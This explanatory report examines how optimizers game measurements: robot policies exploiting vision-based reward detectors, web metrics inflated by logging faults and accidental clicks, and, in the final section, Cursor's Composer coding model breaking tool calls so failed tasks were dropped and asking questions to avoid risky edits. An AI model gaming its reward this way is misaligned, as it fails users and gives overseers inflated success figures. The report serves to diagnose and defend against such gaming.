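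A perfect detector would have scored the wrong-drawer attempts as failures, so this is a gamed measurement. An engineer tracking only the success rate would have seen it rise and might have been satisfied.

### Why the usual accuracy test missed it

Before training, Robometer appeared to be a good detector. If one picks a successful attempt and a failed one at random, Robometer gives the successful one the higher score 85 percent of the time. When the failed attempt is a wrong-drawer failure, the figure drops to 54 percent, barely better than a coin toss. Only 72 of the starting policy's 424 failures were of that kind. Most of the others made little progress and were easy to recognise, with a figure of 91 percent. The overall result is a weighted average of the two:

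0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

Luo and colleagues use a formula to explain why training then increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Suppose training maximizes the reward r but also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, and let β be the strength of that penalty. In the ideal case, the new frequency of each possible attempt is proportional to

old frequency × e^(r/β).

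In the simulation, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. The average over all attempts was 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. If β is 0.5 and every attempt gets its group's average score, the formula multiplies the three groups' shares by about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. After rescaling to total 100 percent, successes rise from 17 to 30 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent, while other failures fall from 69 to 47 percent. Real training follows the formula only roughly, but these figures are close to the measured ones.

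Under light training, a kind of attempt becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts could replace any others, most of which scored badly, so they could become more common without scoring higher than right-drawer attempts.

Stronger training can also make the true result worse. In another simulated experiment, the optimizer could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of movement noise, and it learned to favor those with the highest scores. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 of 64 attempts and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

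The same reasoning gives a test that a builder can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the detector.
4. Reject the detector if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

Luo and colleagues tried this on a second simulated task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube and leave another cube alone. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a wrong stack usually took the place of a right one, and the test compared only the scores for those two outcomes. They predicted that Robometer would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero in the other two.

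The test predicted correctly in all nine of the team's main training studies, and seven of those predictions came before the training. It requires labels for 120 to 512 attempts, compared with the 5,040 attempts in one training run. Its main limit is that people can label only the failures they have already thought of.

### Repairs that failed and one that worked

One fix is to withhold the reward whenever the arm moves an object that the instruction doesn't mention. This failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers and so went unrewarded.

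Another approach was to score each video twice, with the real instruction and with "open the upper drawer", and subtract the second score from the first. The resulting score ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes. Robometer detected that a drawer had opened but did not reliably match the words "middle" and "upper" to the right drawers. Training more gently only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures.

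The repair that worked changes the images before Robometer scores them. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started and renders the frames again. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then appears to have achieved nothing. With this reward, the simulated arm succeeded 31 percent of the time and had wrong-drawer failures 16 percent of the time, about the same as with a reward based on the true drawer position. On the real arm, the figures were 18 and 11 percent. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help.

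This repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back after the attempt, so it won't work for an arm that trains on a real cabinet. The repair also can't correct mistakes about the object that the instruction does name, such as scoring a monkey held above a towel as if it were lying on the towel.

### What other protections cost and miss

| Protection | Main cost | What it can miss |
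|---|---|---|
| More cameras | equipment, and a detector that can combine the views | changes that no camera shows clearly |
| Contact or force sensing | wiring and thresholds for each task | which object the robot touched |
| Negative examples | collecting and labelling failures | kinds of failure not in the examples |
| Human spot checks | a person's time | rare failures, and anything hidden from the person's view |
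| Held-out detector | building and running a second detector | mistakes that both detectors make |

A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the simulated claw and the object. But more views help only if the detector can use them. Schroeder and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini with several combinations of views on ten simulated tasks. Both models did best with the outside camera alone. Adding the wrist camera, which often showed little except the gripper, made their results worse. When given images that combined the two views, the models sometimes reported more than one robot. An engineer should measure the false positive rate again after adding a camera.

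SOLE-R1 often missed brief contacts that cameras barely show, and a force sensor could have registered many of them. The real arms in that study had force sensors, but the researchers didn't use them. On the drawer task, a force sensor would have been little help by itself, because pulling the upper handle takes much the same force as pulling the middle one. A position sensor on each drawer would have shown which one the robot had opened, but everything the robot might open would need its own sensor.

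Training on negative examples has the strongest experimental support. Without the mismatched instructions and shortened videos in its training data, a smaller version of RoboReward had an average error of 1.45 points instead of 0.85. When Schroeder and colleagues removed the realistic failures from SOLE-R1's training data, robots gamed its score more often. For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled attempts, some by policies that had already learned to exploit a detector. Training a simulated arm with this classifier raised success by 16 percentage points with no increase in wrong-drawer failures. Adding Robometer made no further difference. But the classifier works only for that task, and RoboReward and Robometer both still confused two drawers after training on thousands of mismatched examples.

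Human checks work best on attempts that the detector passed, because only those can be false positives. In the example with 10,000 attempts, a random sample of 100 from all attempts would contain about two false positives, while a sample of 100 from those that passed would contain about 68. The checks also have to continue during training, because the robot may not make the important mistake until later. How many attempts to check depends on how rare the failure is. The person should look at the real scene or at a different camera view, because the view that the detector uses won't reveal a trick like the claw's.

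A held-out detector scores the robot's attempts but never contributes to its reward. It can work as an independent check if it makes different mistakes from the detector that supplies the reward. RoboReward and Robometer would be a poor pair because both started from versions of the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and learned from two of the same collections of robot videos. On the drawer task, RoboReward gave failures involving the wrong drawer an average score of 0.95, the same as successes. An engineer who trained an arm with Robometer and checked it with RoboReward would have seen both scores go up. A ruler on the drawer would be a better check than a second large model.

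### Robots in commercial service

None of these cases involves a robot in commercial service. The four recent papers describe laboratory arms and simulations, and the published collections contain no commercial cases. The best evidence from hardware comes from the real arm that learned from RoboReward's false positives and the policies that opened the wrong drawer after training in simulation.

A company could have this problem without noticing. Suppose a warehouse robot packs items into boxes, and its maker regularly retrains it on the attempts that a camera-based detector passed. If the maker also uses that detector to measure the robot's success rate, the reported rate could rise while more customers receive the wrong item. Weighing each box would catch some of the mistakes. Customers' complaints would reveal others, but only if someone matched each complaint to the detector's record of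 that attempt.

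## Counting clicks and viewing time

Companies want to measure how interested visitors are in what a website shows them. The site can't observe interest, so companies use records of what visitors click and how long videos run as a stand-in. Ranking models and product teams both optimize these numbers. A ranking model predicts which items people will click or watch and puts those first, while a product team tries changes to a page and keeps the ones that raise the numbers.

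The reported cases in this section come from deployed services with real users. Most of the accounts come from company employees, who saw the logs but often had to keep the absolute figures secret.

### How a click becomes a number

When a reader taps a headline on a news page, the tap goes through these steps:

1. Code in the page notices the tap and creates an event, which is a record of what the reader pressed and when.
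2. The device sends the event to the company's server, either at once or later in a batch.
3. Programs on the server delete duplicates, remove traffic that seems to come from bots (automated visitors), and join events that belong to the same visit.
4. A formula turns the remaining events into a metric, such as clicks per user.
5. A ranking model learns from the result, or a product team uses it to choose between two versions of the page.

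Teams usually make that choice with an A/B test. The company randomly assigns each user to the existing version (the control) or the changed version (the treatment). Other differences between the two groups should roughly even out, so a clear difference in the metric should come from the change. But the change can affect the metric at any of the five steps, and only some of those effects involve the user's interest.

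| Step | What can raise the count without more interest |
|---|---|
| Event | ads placed where thumbs land by mistake, videos that start by themselves |
| Message | anything that gives the device more time to send its events |
| Cleaning | bots that the filter misses, lost records of inactive users |
| Metric | a denominator that leaves out short views |
| Choice of version | running many tests, some of which look good by chance |

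### Worse search results, more searches

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a fault gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were less useful.

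Bing's executives wanted to raise its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the fault looked like a success by their own long-term goals. As in the boat race, the count was accurate, so the company had to change the target.

Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of searches into three factors:

searches = users × sessions per user × searches per session.

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month and makes 2 searches in each, for a total of 20. If bad results push this to 2.5 searches per session but the user comes back only 9 times, the total rises to 22.5 even though the user has begun to leave. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so the useful measure is sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of its criterion. A drop in searches per session is good only if people are completing their tasks, because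 they may also search less when they have given up.

The better target is harder to measure. The uncertainty in a percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation / mean) / √(number of users).

Running a test longer brings in more users, which reduces the uncertainty in most metrics. But over a 31-day period, the standard deviation of sessions per user grew faster than the mean, which almost cancelled the benefit of the extra users. A team that wants a more precise answer for sessions per user has to put more users into the test each day, which gives it a reason to prefer a metric such as clicks.

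Bing's search results got worse by accident, and the engineers recognised the fault. An automatic system that kept whichever version produced more searches and revenue would have kept the faulty one.

### Recovering lost clicks

In another Bing experiment, engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, yet users seemed to click more.

Many sites record a click by having the browser request an invisible one-pixel image from the company's server. This request is called a beacon. Chrome, Firefox and Safari often cancelled the request when the user moved on to the next page, and Safari sometimes lost more than 50 percent of beacons. The added code briefly delayed the move to the next page, so more beacons arrived.

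Suppose users click 100,000 times on each of two versions of a page, one normal and one slower. The normal version loses 10 percent of the beacons and the slower one loses 6 percent, so the server counts 90,000 and 94,000 clicks. The measured improvement M is 4,000 clicks, but the true improvement V is zero, so the error e is 4,000. An optimizer rewarded for recorded clicks would learn to make pages slower, which users dislike.

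Kohavi and colleagues had seen several changes with this effect. When the MSN home page opened its Hotmail link in a new tab, the original page stayed open and had more time to send the beacon. For browsers other than Internet Explorer, most of the recorded increase in clicks was false. Internet Explorer completed its beacon requests even after the user had left the page, so the engineers had a simple check. If clicks rise only in the other browsers, the change has probably affected the recording.

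Phones lose events for other reasons. Skype's app stored most events until the phone was on wifi, and dropped the oldest ones when the store filled up. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of a new way to deliver notifications that kept the app awake a few seconds longer, so it could send more of its stored events. Some call statistics changed sharply, including the share of calls that connected. Related statistics stayed flat because they came from Skype's servers, which had not lost any events.

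Losing records of poor results can also look like an improvement. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which a new design for Skype's satisfaction survey appeared to raise users' ratings by 8 percent. A software fault had stopped the new version from sending in poor ratings. After the team repaired it and repeated the test, the two designs showed no statistical difference. A product team that chose the version with the higher ratings would have kept the fault.

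### The filter that removed the keenest users

A team tested 16 slides instead of 12 in the slide show of large pictures on the MSN home page. They expected people to use the page more, but the results showed a clear drop in measured use. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that the bot filter counted how many different actions each visitor took and removed visitors with extreme values. The longer slide show made some people so active that the filter classified them as bots. After the team adjusted the filter, the results showed a big increase from the same change.

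Wrongly removing 1% of the users in one group can be enough to cause such a reversal. Suppose each version has 500,000 users, and the control group averages 10 clicks per user while the treatment group averages 10.5. The filter wrongly removes 5,000 people from the treatment group who clicked 100 times each. The remaining 495,000 average 9.6 clicks, so V is 0.5, M is −0.4 and e is −0.9.

The missing users gave the MSN fault away. When the sizes of the two groups differ from the planned split by more than chance allows, experimenters call it a sample ratio mismatch. In the example, an even split of the 995,000 remaining users would put 497,500 in each group, so each group is off by 2,500. The chi-square statistic squares each gap, divides it by the expected number and adds the results:

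2,500² / 497,500 + 2,500² / 497,500 ≈ 25.

With correct assignment and logging, chance would produce a chi-square of 25 or more about once in two million tests. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the company's system withholds the results of any test for which this probability is below one in 2,000, which corresponds to a chi-square of about 12. At 25, the team can't trust the records and has to find the cause before it looks at the clicks.

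The ratio alone is not enough to make this judgement. A split of 500 to 495 has the same 1 percent gap, but its chi-square is only 0.025.

In one analysis, about 6 percent of Microsoft's tests had a sample ratio mismatch. LinkedIn used to find mismatches in about 10 percent of the tests where it analysed only users who met some condition. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019), based on more than 25 products at four companies, compares a mismatch to a fever because many faults can cause it. Spotify's *What is a Sample Ratio Mismatch?* says the fault almost always arises after the random assignment. For example, a bot filter that relies on a page's structure may remove more people from one group if the treatment changes that structure.

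*Taxonomy Of Causes*, a list of known faults, includes several that resemble the lost beacons. A faster page can send its first event before an impatient visitor leaves, so more visitors appear in the log. If a version records more kinds of event, at least one event from each visitor is more likely to reach the log. A crash can destroy the records of the visitors it affected.

To find the cause, engineers usually start by repeating the chi-square test for each browser, country or type of device. If only one browser has a mismatch, the change probably affected loading or logging in that browser. Engineers also check any condition used to select users. Suppose a shop adds a box for coupon codes and analyses only people who saw it. Nobody in the control group saw the box, so the shop has to record who in that group would have seen it.

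Selecting users by something the treatment can change can mislead even when no data is missing. In one Bing test, sessions per user rose both among users who had seen a certain kind of extra link and among those who hadn't, but not among all users combined. This can happen when the treatment moves users from one group to the other. For example, three users who see the link might have 10, 8 and 6 sessions, averaging 8, while three who don't see it have 4, 3 and 2, averaging 3. If the new version stops showing the link to the user with 6 sessions, the averages rise to 9 and 3.75, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

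*Taxonomy Of Causes* similarly suggests filtering out bots using only information from before the test, so that the treatment can't affect who is removed. But such a filter can't catch a bot that first appears during the test. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend counting the values that the filter changes or removes in each group, which would have exposed the MSN fault directly.

### What a denominator leaves out

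Many metrics divide one count by another, and a change in the denominator can make the result misleading. When MSN moved a block of links higher up its home page, clicks on the block rose by 74 percent and views of it rose by 200 percent. Its click rate, the share of views that led to a click, therefore fell by 40 percent. A team judged on click rate could exploit this by showing its links only to the people most likely to click them, which would raise the rate while reducing the number of clicks.

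Facebook's best-known measurement error was also in a denominator. The site counted videos that started automatically as the user scrolled past as plays, but counted a view only after three seconds. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Facebook overestimates time people spend watching videos*, the company said it had defined average viewing time as total time watched divided by the number of people who played the video, but had actually divided by the number who watched for at least three seconds.

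Suppose 100 people play a video. Forty scroll past after 1 second and 60 watch for 16 seconds, so the total is 1,000 seconds and the correct average is 10. Dividing that total by 60 gives 16.7 seconds, which is 67 percent too high and longer than anybody watched. Leaving the short plays out of both the total and the count would have given 16. In *Facebook and left censoring*, Peng (2016) calls the error left censoring, based on a newspaper's description that Facebook had counted only the longer views.

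Facebook told the advertising agency Publicis Media that the average was probably 60 to 80 percent too high, Fortune (2016) reported. Under the formula, the error depends only on the ratio of plays to views, so an error of that size means 1.6 to 1.8 plays for each view. Between 38 and 44 percent of plays must therefore have ended within three seconds. Anything that added very short plays would have lowered the correct average and slightly raised the published one.

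Facebook corrected the formula and renamed the metric "average watch time". Advertisers sued and, after seeing about 80,000 pages of internal records, alleged that the company had known about the error since January 2015 and that the true overstatement was 150 to 900 percent, according to Fortune (2018). By the same arithmetic, an overstatement that large would mean that 60 to 90 percent of plays ended within three seconds. Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook agreed to pay $40 million to settle but still called the suit without merit. Facebook admitted that the formula was wrong, but the claim that anyone left it wrong on purpose remains an allegation, so this is not a confirmed case of gaming.

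Even a correct formula can't tell whether anyone is watching a video as it plays. In 2015 Facebook announced that its users watched eight billion videos a day, twice as many as it had reported that April. Griffith (2015), in *Facebook video is huge and growing like crazy*, names autoplay as one of two sources of the growth. The three-second rule excludes videos that people scroll straight past, but Techdirt's *Facebook Video Metrics Crossed The Line* (2016) points out that a video can play to the end while the user reads the post above it.

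How a platform defines its audience can matter just as much. Facebook used to count a post as having reached people once it was placed in their feed, even if they never scrolled down to it. In *An Update on Metrics and Reporting* (2016), the company said it would count only posts that had appeared on the screen, and estimated that this would lower reported reach by 20 percent on average. A page owner who compared the months before and after the switch would have seen a drop even if people were seeing the page's posts as often as before.

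Facebook also ranked videos partly by the percentage of each video that a person watched. A 30-second clip watched to the end scored 100 percent, while a 10-minute film watched for 5 minutes scored 50. A publisher could therefore raise its score by making its videos shorter. In *Updating How We Account For Video Completion Rates* (2017), Facebook said it would give the percentage more weight for longer videos, to avoid penalising them. It didn't say that publishers had been exploiting the rule. If Facebook ranked videos by total seconds watched instead, publishers could gain by padding them.

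### Clicks made by mistake

Many advertisers pay for each click, and the network that places the advertisements shares the money with the publisher, the owner of the site or app where they appear. On a small screen, people often press an advertisement by accident and go straight back. These clicks are logged correctly, but they don't show any interest in the advertisement.

Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, looked for accidental clicks in Yahoo's mobile apps using dwell time, the time between a click and the user's return to the app. For each advertisement, they fitted up to three overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of the dwell times. They interpreted the curve with the shortest dwell times as accidental clicks and the other two as short and long visits. Three curves fitted best for most advertisements in Yahoo's main app, 83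 percent in one month and 65 percent in another.

The researchers calculated the median of the lowest curve for each advertisement, then used the median of those values as the cut-off, which came to 2.1 or 2.2 seconds. When they set a separate cut-off for each app, it was typically about 2.4 seconds on Android and 1.8 seconds on iOS. These cut-offs are cautious. Under the model, half of an advertisement's accidental clicks last longer than their median, so the rule misses about half of them.

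Nobody asked the users whether they had meant to click, so the method has no direct check. In a sample of 40 advertisements, however, dwell time was typically about 308 seconds after clicks that led to a purchase or another result the advertiser wanted, compared with 26 seconds after other clicks.

They proposed charging less for accidental clicks, by an amount that depends on the app:

reduced price = full price × (share of intended clicks in this app / share in the best app).

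If 76 percent of the clicks in an app are intended and the best app has 95 percent, an accidental click in the first app costs 80 percent (76/95) of the full price. The stated aim was to give advertisers the same return in every app, but the discount as described doesn't do this. With a full price of $1, 100 clicks in the weaker app would cost 76 × $1 + 24 × $0.80 = $95.20 and include 76 intended clicks. In the best app, $100 would buy 95 intended clicks. Equal returns would require the lower price for all 100 clicks in the weaker app, not only the accidental ones.

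Accidental clicks also mislead the ranking model. Kaplan, Krasne and colleagues (2021) studied the same advertising network under a later owner in *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising*. They compared two campaigns shown in the same position on one site. One had a 45.5 percent higher total click rate, but its rate of clicks shorter than three seconds was only 6.1 percent higher. Very short clicks therefore seem to depend far more on the page than on the advertisement, so a model trained on them learns about the page's layout.

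Tolomei and colleagues reported that removing these clicks from the training data raised the click rate by 3.9 percent and revenue by 0.2 percent. But Kaplan and colleagues say that the network never adopted this fix, because in live tests the model predicted too few clicks and lost auctions that it should have won.

The network ranks each advertisement by its price per click times its predicted click rate. Suppose 1,000 displays of an advertisement bring 20 intended clicks and 5 accidental ones, at $1 each. The advertiser pays $25, but a model trained without the accidental clicks predicts $20, so the advertisement loses to a competitor worth $22.

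Kaplan and colleagues kept the total number of clicks correct but spread the accidental ones across all displays without an intended click. An intended click counts as 1. Every other display, even one with an accidental click, counts as the probability of an accidental click there. A second model estimates that probability from the page, the device and the user, but not from the advertisement. In the example, the 980 displays without an intended click would each count as about 0.005. They add up to 5, so the total is still 25, but no particular advertisement gets credit for an accidental click. In a live test, this raised revenue by 1.18 percent.

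The repair helps the model learn what people like, but it doesn't reduce the number of mistaken clicks, which the researchers say was not their aim. Their data on such clicks was also limited, because they knew the dwell time for only 13 percent of all clicks. They treated the rest as intended, which put the share of clicks lasting less than three seconds at 4.2 percent. Among clicks with a known dwell time, the share was about 32 percent, so mistaken clicks could be much more common than the 4.2 percent figure suggests.

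### Records that outsiders can change

Publishers are outside the advertising network and earn money from each click. Kaplan and colleagues say that accidental clicks come mostly from poor "or even malicious" page design, with buttons and links placed close to advertisements. A publisher who does this on purpose is gaming the measurement without altering the click log. Kaplan and colleagues don't count such pages, and a crowded layout doesn't show whether the publisher intended the accidental clicks.

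Some records are stored on the user's device before they reach the server. *Taxonomy Of Causes* warns that a skilled user could open the browser's storage, find the batch of waiting events and add hundreds of invented users to it, but it doesn't report a case of this happening. It recommends making the batch hard to alter and raising an alarm when one device reports an unusual number of users.

Suppose a library of electronic books pays authors for each page read, but the reading device reports only the furthest page opened. An author could put a link at the front of a 500-page book that jumps to the end, and would be paid for 500 pages whenever a reader followed it. Recording the time spent on each page would stop this trick, but an author could still pay people to turn the pages.

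### Checking the counts

An identical-version test, or A/A test, splits users into two groups but shows both the same page. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, about 5 percent of such comparisons should show a significant difference by chance. If many more do, something is wrong with the assignment, the logging or the statistics. Kohavi and colleagues call the A/A test their most useful tool for finding faults and recommend running such tests all the time. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) also treats A/A tests and the sample ratio test as necessary checks on an automated testing system.

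An A/A test compares identical versions, so it can't find a fault that appears only when the versions differ. Two identical pages lose the same share of beacons, and a bot filter misclassifies users equally often on two slide shows with 12 pictures each. An A/A test would have missed both the false clicks at Bing and the missing users at MSN.

The sample ratio test counts users, so it can miss lost events from people who are still in the log, or a fault that affects a small part of the population. OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking app, tested one introductory screen against three. A fault stopped the three-screen version from reporting people who gave up during the introduction. Among new users, the groups differed in size by about 4 percent, but the comparison of all users passed the test and showed more activity with one screen. When the team repaired the fault and repeated the experiment,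 the improvement disappeared.

Comparing device records with server records can show how many events are missing. Skype's servers record every connected call, so if they list 1,000 participants and only 960 of the matching device records arrive, the loss is 4 percent. This works well only for calls that connected, because a call that failed before it reached the server leaves nothing to compare.

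Some events, such as a user's rating of a call, have no server record. For these, Gupchup and colleagues had each device number its events. If events 11, 12, 14, 15 and 17 arrive, then 13 and 16 are missing, so two of seven events were lost. If event 18 is also lost, the loss can't be detected until a later event arrives, so the method underestimates losses for people who rarely use the app. The method needed at least two weeks of data to cover enough users, while many Skype tests ran for only days. On calls that both methods could measure, their estimates differed by less than half a percentage point.

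A test can be unreliable even when both groups lose the same share of their data. In an experiment on Skype's video software, each version lost more than 10 percent of its video records, and the remaining records showed no difference. Gupchup and colleagues calculated that the new software reduced the time that video was frozen by 2.5 percent under a favourable assumption about the missing calls, and increased it by 2.4 percent under an unfavourable one, so they classified the result as inconclusive. They set a target for Skype of no more than 5 percent loss, and later got below 2 percent for the events used in experiments, partly by sending important events first and making each event smaller.

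Even a complete log can cover a different group of people after an app changes. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2020) warn in *How to Measure Your App* that a change can affect how much people use an app, and therefore whose phones supply the measurements. If an improvement leads owners of old, slow phones to open the app more often, the app's average loading time may get worse. Their remedies, which Snap uses, include calculating the metric for each user and estimating missing values.

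A chance result can pass all of these checks. If a company tests 1,000 changes that make no difference, about 50 will show a significant effect, half of them in the right direction, so a team that keeps every apparent improvement will keep about 25 useless changes. Bing repeats any test that shows an improvement in a key metric. In one case, a rare improvement had only a 2.9 percent probability of arising by chance, but it disappeared when the team repeated the test with twice as many users.

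Some effects are real but short-lived. Microsoft's Edge browser showed certain users a one-time message suggesting that they add a favourite site to the new-tab page. Over four weeks, clicks on the favourite sites rose by 2.1 percent. Dmitriev and colleagues separated the visit on which people saw the message from their later visits, and found no significant effect on the later ones.

A company can detect this kind of fading on a larger scale with a holdout group, a small random set of users who stay on the old version for months while everyone else receives the changes. Suppose a site adopts 20 changes in a year, each of which appeared to raise clicks by 1 percent in a two-week test. Together they should raise clicks by about 22 percent. If the other users click only 6 percent more than the holdout group, most of the measured gain came from chance, novelty or overlap between the changes.

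Holdout groups also have drawbacks. Their users go without improvements that work. People who delete their cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a browser, may end up in a different group. If publishers shorten their videos to suit a new ranking rule, the holdout group sees the shorter videos too, so the comparison misses that effect. The group's clicks also go through the same logs as everyone else's, so a version that records more clicks without users clicking more will look better in a year-long comparison as well as a two-week one.

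The groups in a test also have to be comparable at the start. After a fault gave some Bing users a very bad experience, their behaviour had still not fully recovered three months later. Reusing those users as a group in another test would have biased the results. Kohavi and colleagues recommend reassigning users to groups for each experiment.

They also give a reason not to extend every test. In their experience, true delayed effects were rare, and they couldn't find any experiment in which one had turned a significant loss into a significant gain, or the reverse. That is useful evidence about Microsoft's tests, most of which lasted weeks, but it is less useful for judging a change that wears out users' patience over a year, which a test of that length could not have detected.

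## Learning from usage logs and timing software

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains the assistant's coding model, Composer, on records of users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. It also reports two ways in which Composer gamed its reward. Both happened in deployment with a learning algorithm as the optimizer, a combination missing from the published collections of cases.

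### From a user's reaction to a reward

Composer reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. Each training cycle works like this:

1. Code in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work.
2. Programs on Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these sessions and turn the responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
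4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, users receive the new version, and their reactions to it start the next cycle.

The cycle is short because this kind of training works best on data from the version being trained. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

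The post doesn't list the reactions that count or their weights. An open re-creation of a simpler Cursor feature, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, shows how crude such a signal can be. The editor reports a suggestion as accepted if the user presses the Tab key, and as rejected if ten seconds pass without it. The training program therefore receives a rejection even when a programmer likes a suggestion but needs eleven seconds to read it.

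Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor's post gives no absolute rates or margins of error. It also doesn't say whether the first two measures were used in the reward, and if they were, they aren't independent evidence of improvement.

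### What a dropped record is worth

Composer writes tool calls to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer could get an example discarded by writing a broken one. It learned to do this on tasks it would probably fail, and so it never received the negative reward.

Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30 percent chance of success. An attempt is then worth

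0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

on average, while a dropped record is worth 0. The table shows how the comparison changes with the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, dropped | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 70% | +0.4 | 0 | −1 |

While Cursor discarded the records of broken calls, making one was better than attempting any task with less than a 50 percent chance of success. Once broken calls count as failures, a real attempt is better even when the chance of success is only 10 percent.

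A record missing from the training data can still affect what a model learns. On hard tasks, honest attempts are mostly penalized, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so the responses that aren't penalized become more likely. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke its calls "deliberately", but this process doesn't require intention.

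The incentive to make broken calls can be stronger than the table suggests. Many training methods subtract the average reward from each reward, so that only better-than-average behaviour becomes more likely. A dropped record then has the same effect as an average result. If Composer succeeded on 70 percent of its tasks, its average reward would be 0.4, and a broken call would be a better choice than an honest attempt on any task with less than a 70 percent chance of success. As hard tasks disappeared from the data, the average would rise, and Composer would benefit from avoiding still more tasks.

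The recorded success rate would rise even though Composer completed fewer requests. Suppose users make 100 requests, of which 60 are easy, with a 90 percent chance of success, and 40 are hard, with a 30 percent chance. Composer completes 66 on average if it attempts them all. If it breaks its calls on the hard ones, it completes only 54, but the log includes only the 60 easy requests, so the measured success rate rises from 66 to 90 percent. In percentage points, the measured improvement M is 24, the true improvement V is −12 and the error e is 36.

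Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. This works only if the penalty is large enough. If a broken call scored −0.3, it would still beat an attempt with a 30 percent chance of success, which scores −0.4 on average. In its post, Cursor doesn't say how anyone noticed the problem. In the example, counting dropped records would have revealed it, because their share would have risen from almost nothing to 40 percent of requests.

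A penalty at the end of a task also becomes less effective as tasks get longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, explains that one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For that version, Cursor added a correction at the point of the mistake. The training program inserts a hint there, such as a list of available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's predictions. It then trains the model to make similar predictions without the hint.

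Some researchers leave attempts that exceed the maximum length out of training, so a failing model can avoid a penalty by writing past the limit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites one team whose model's outputs grew too quickly under this rule. Cursor saw no benefit from the rule in small trials and kept over-long attempts in its own simulated training.

### Questions instead of edits

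Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function, which the post doesn't explain, meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses containing an edit would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits.

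Giving zero for doing nothing is not always a mistake. Cursor also has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth

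0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The zero is there to keep the model quiet when it would probably be wrong.

A programmer loses little when Tab suggests nothing, because they can carry on typing, but someone who asks Composer for a change and gets a question still doesn't have the change. A flat score of zero for asking also treats useful and pointless questions alike. A better reward would depend on the final outcome of the request. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and we deduct 0.1 for the user's time when Composer asks a question. Editing at once, with a 30 percent chance of success, has an expected score of −0.4. A useful question that raises the chance to 80 percent scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so asking is better. A pointless question leaves the chance at 30 percent and scores −0.5, so editing at once is better.

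Tab's acceptance rate, like the click rate on MSN's links, should be read alongside a count. After training, the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). The improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. For Composer 1.5, Cursor published the change in how often edits lasted, but not the change in the number of lasting edits per request.

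### Whether real users make gaming harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk in live training but "harder for the model to get away with". They write that a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a kind of bug report.

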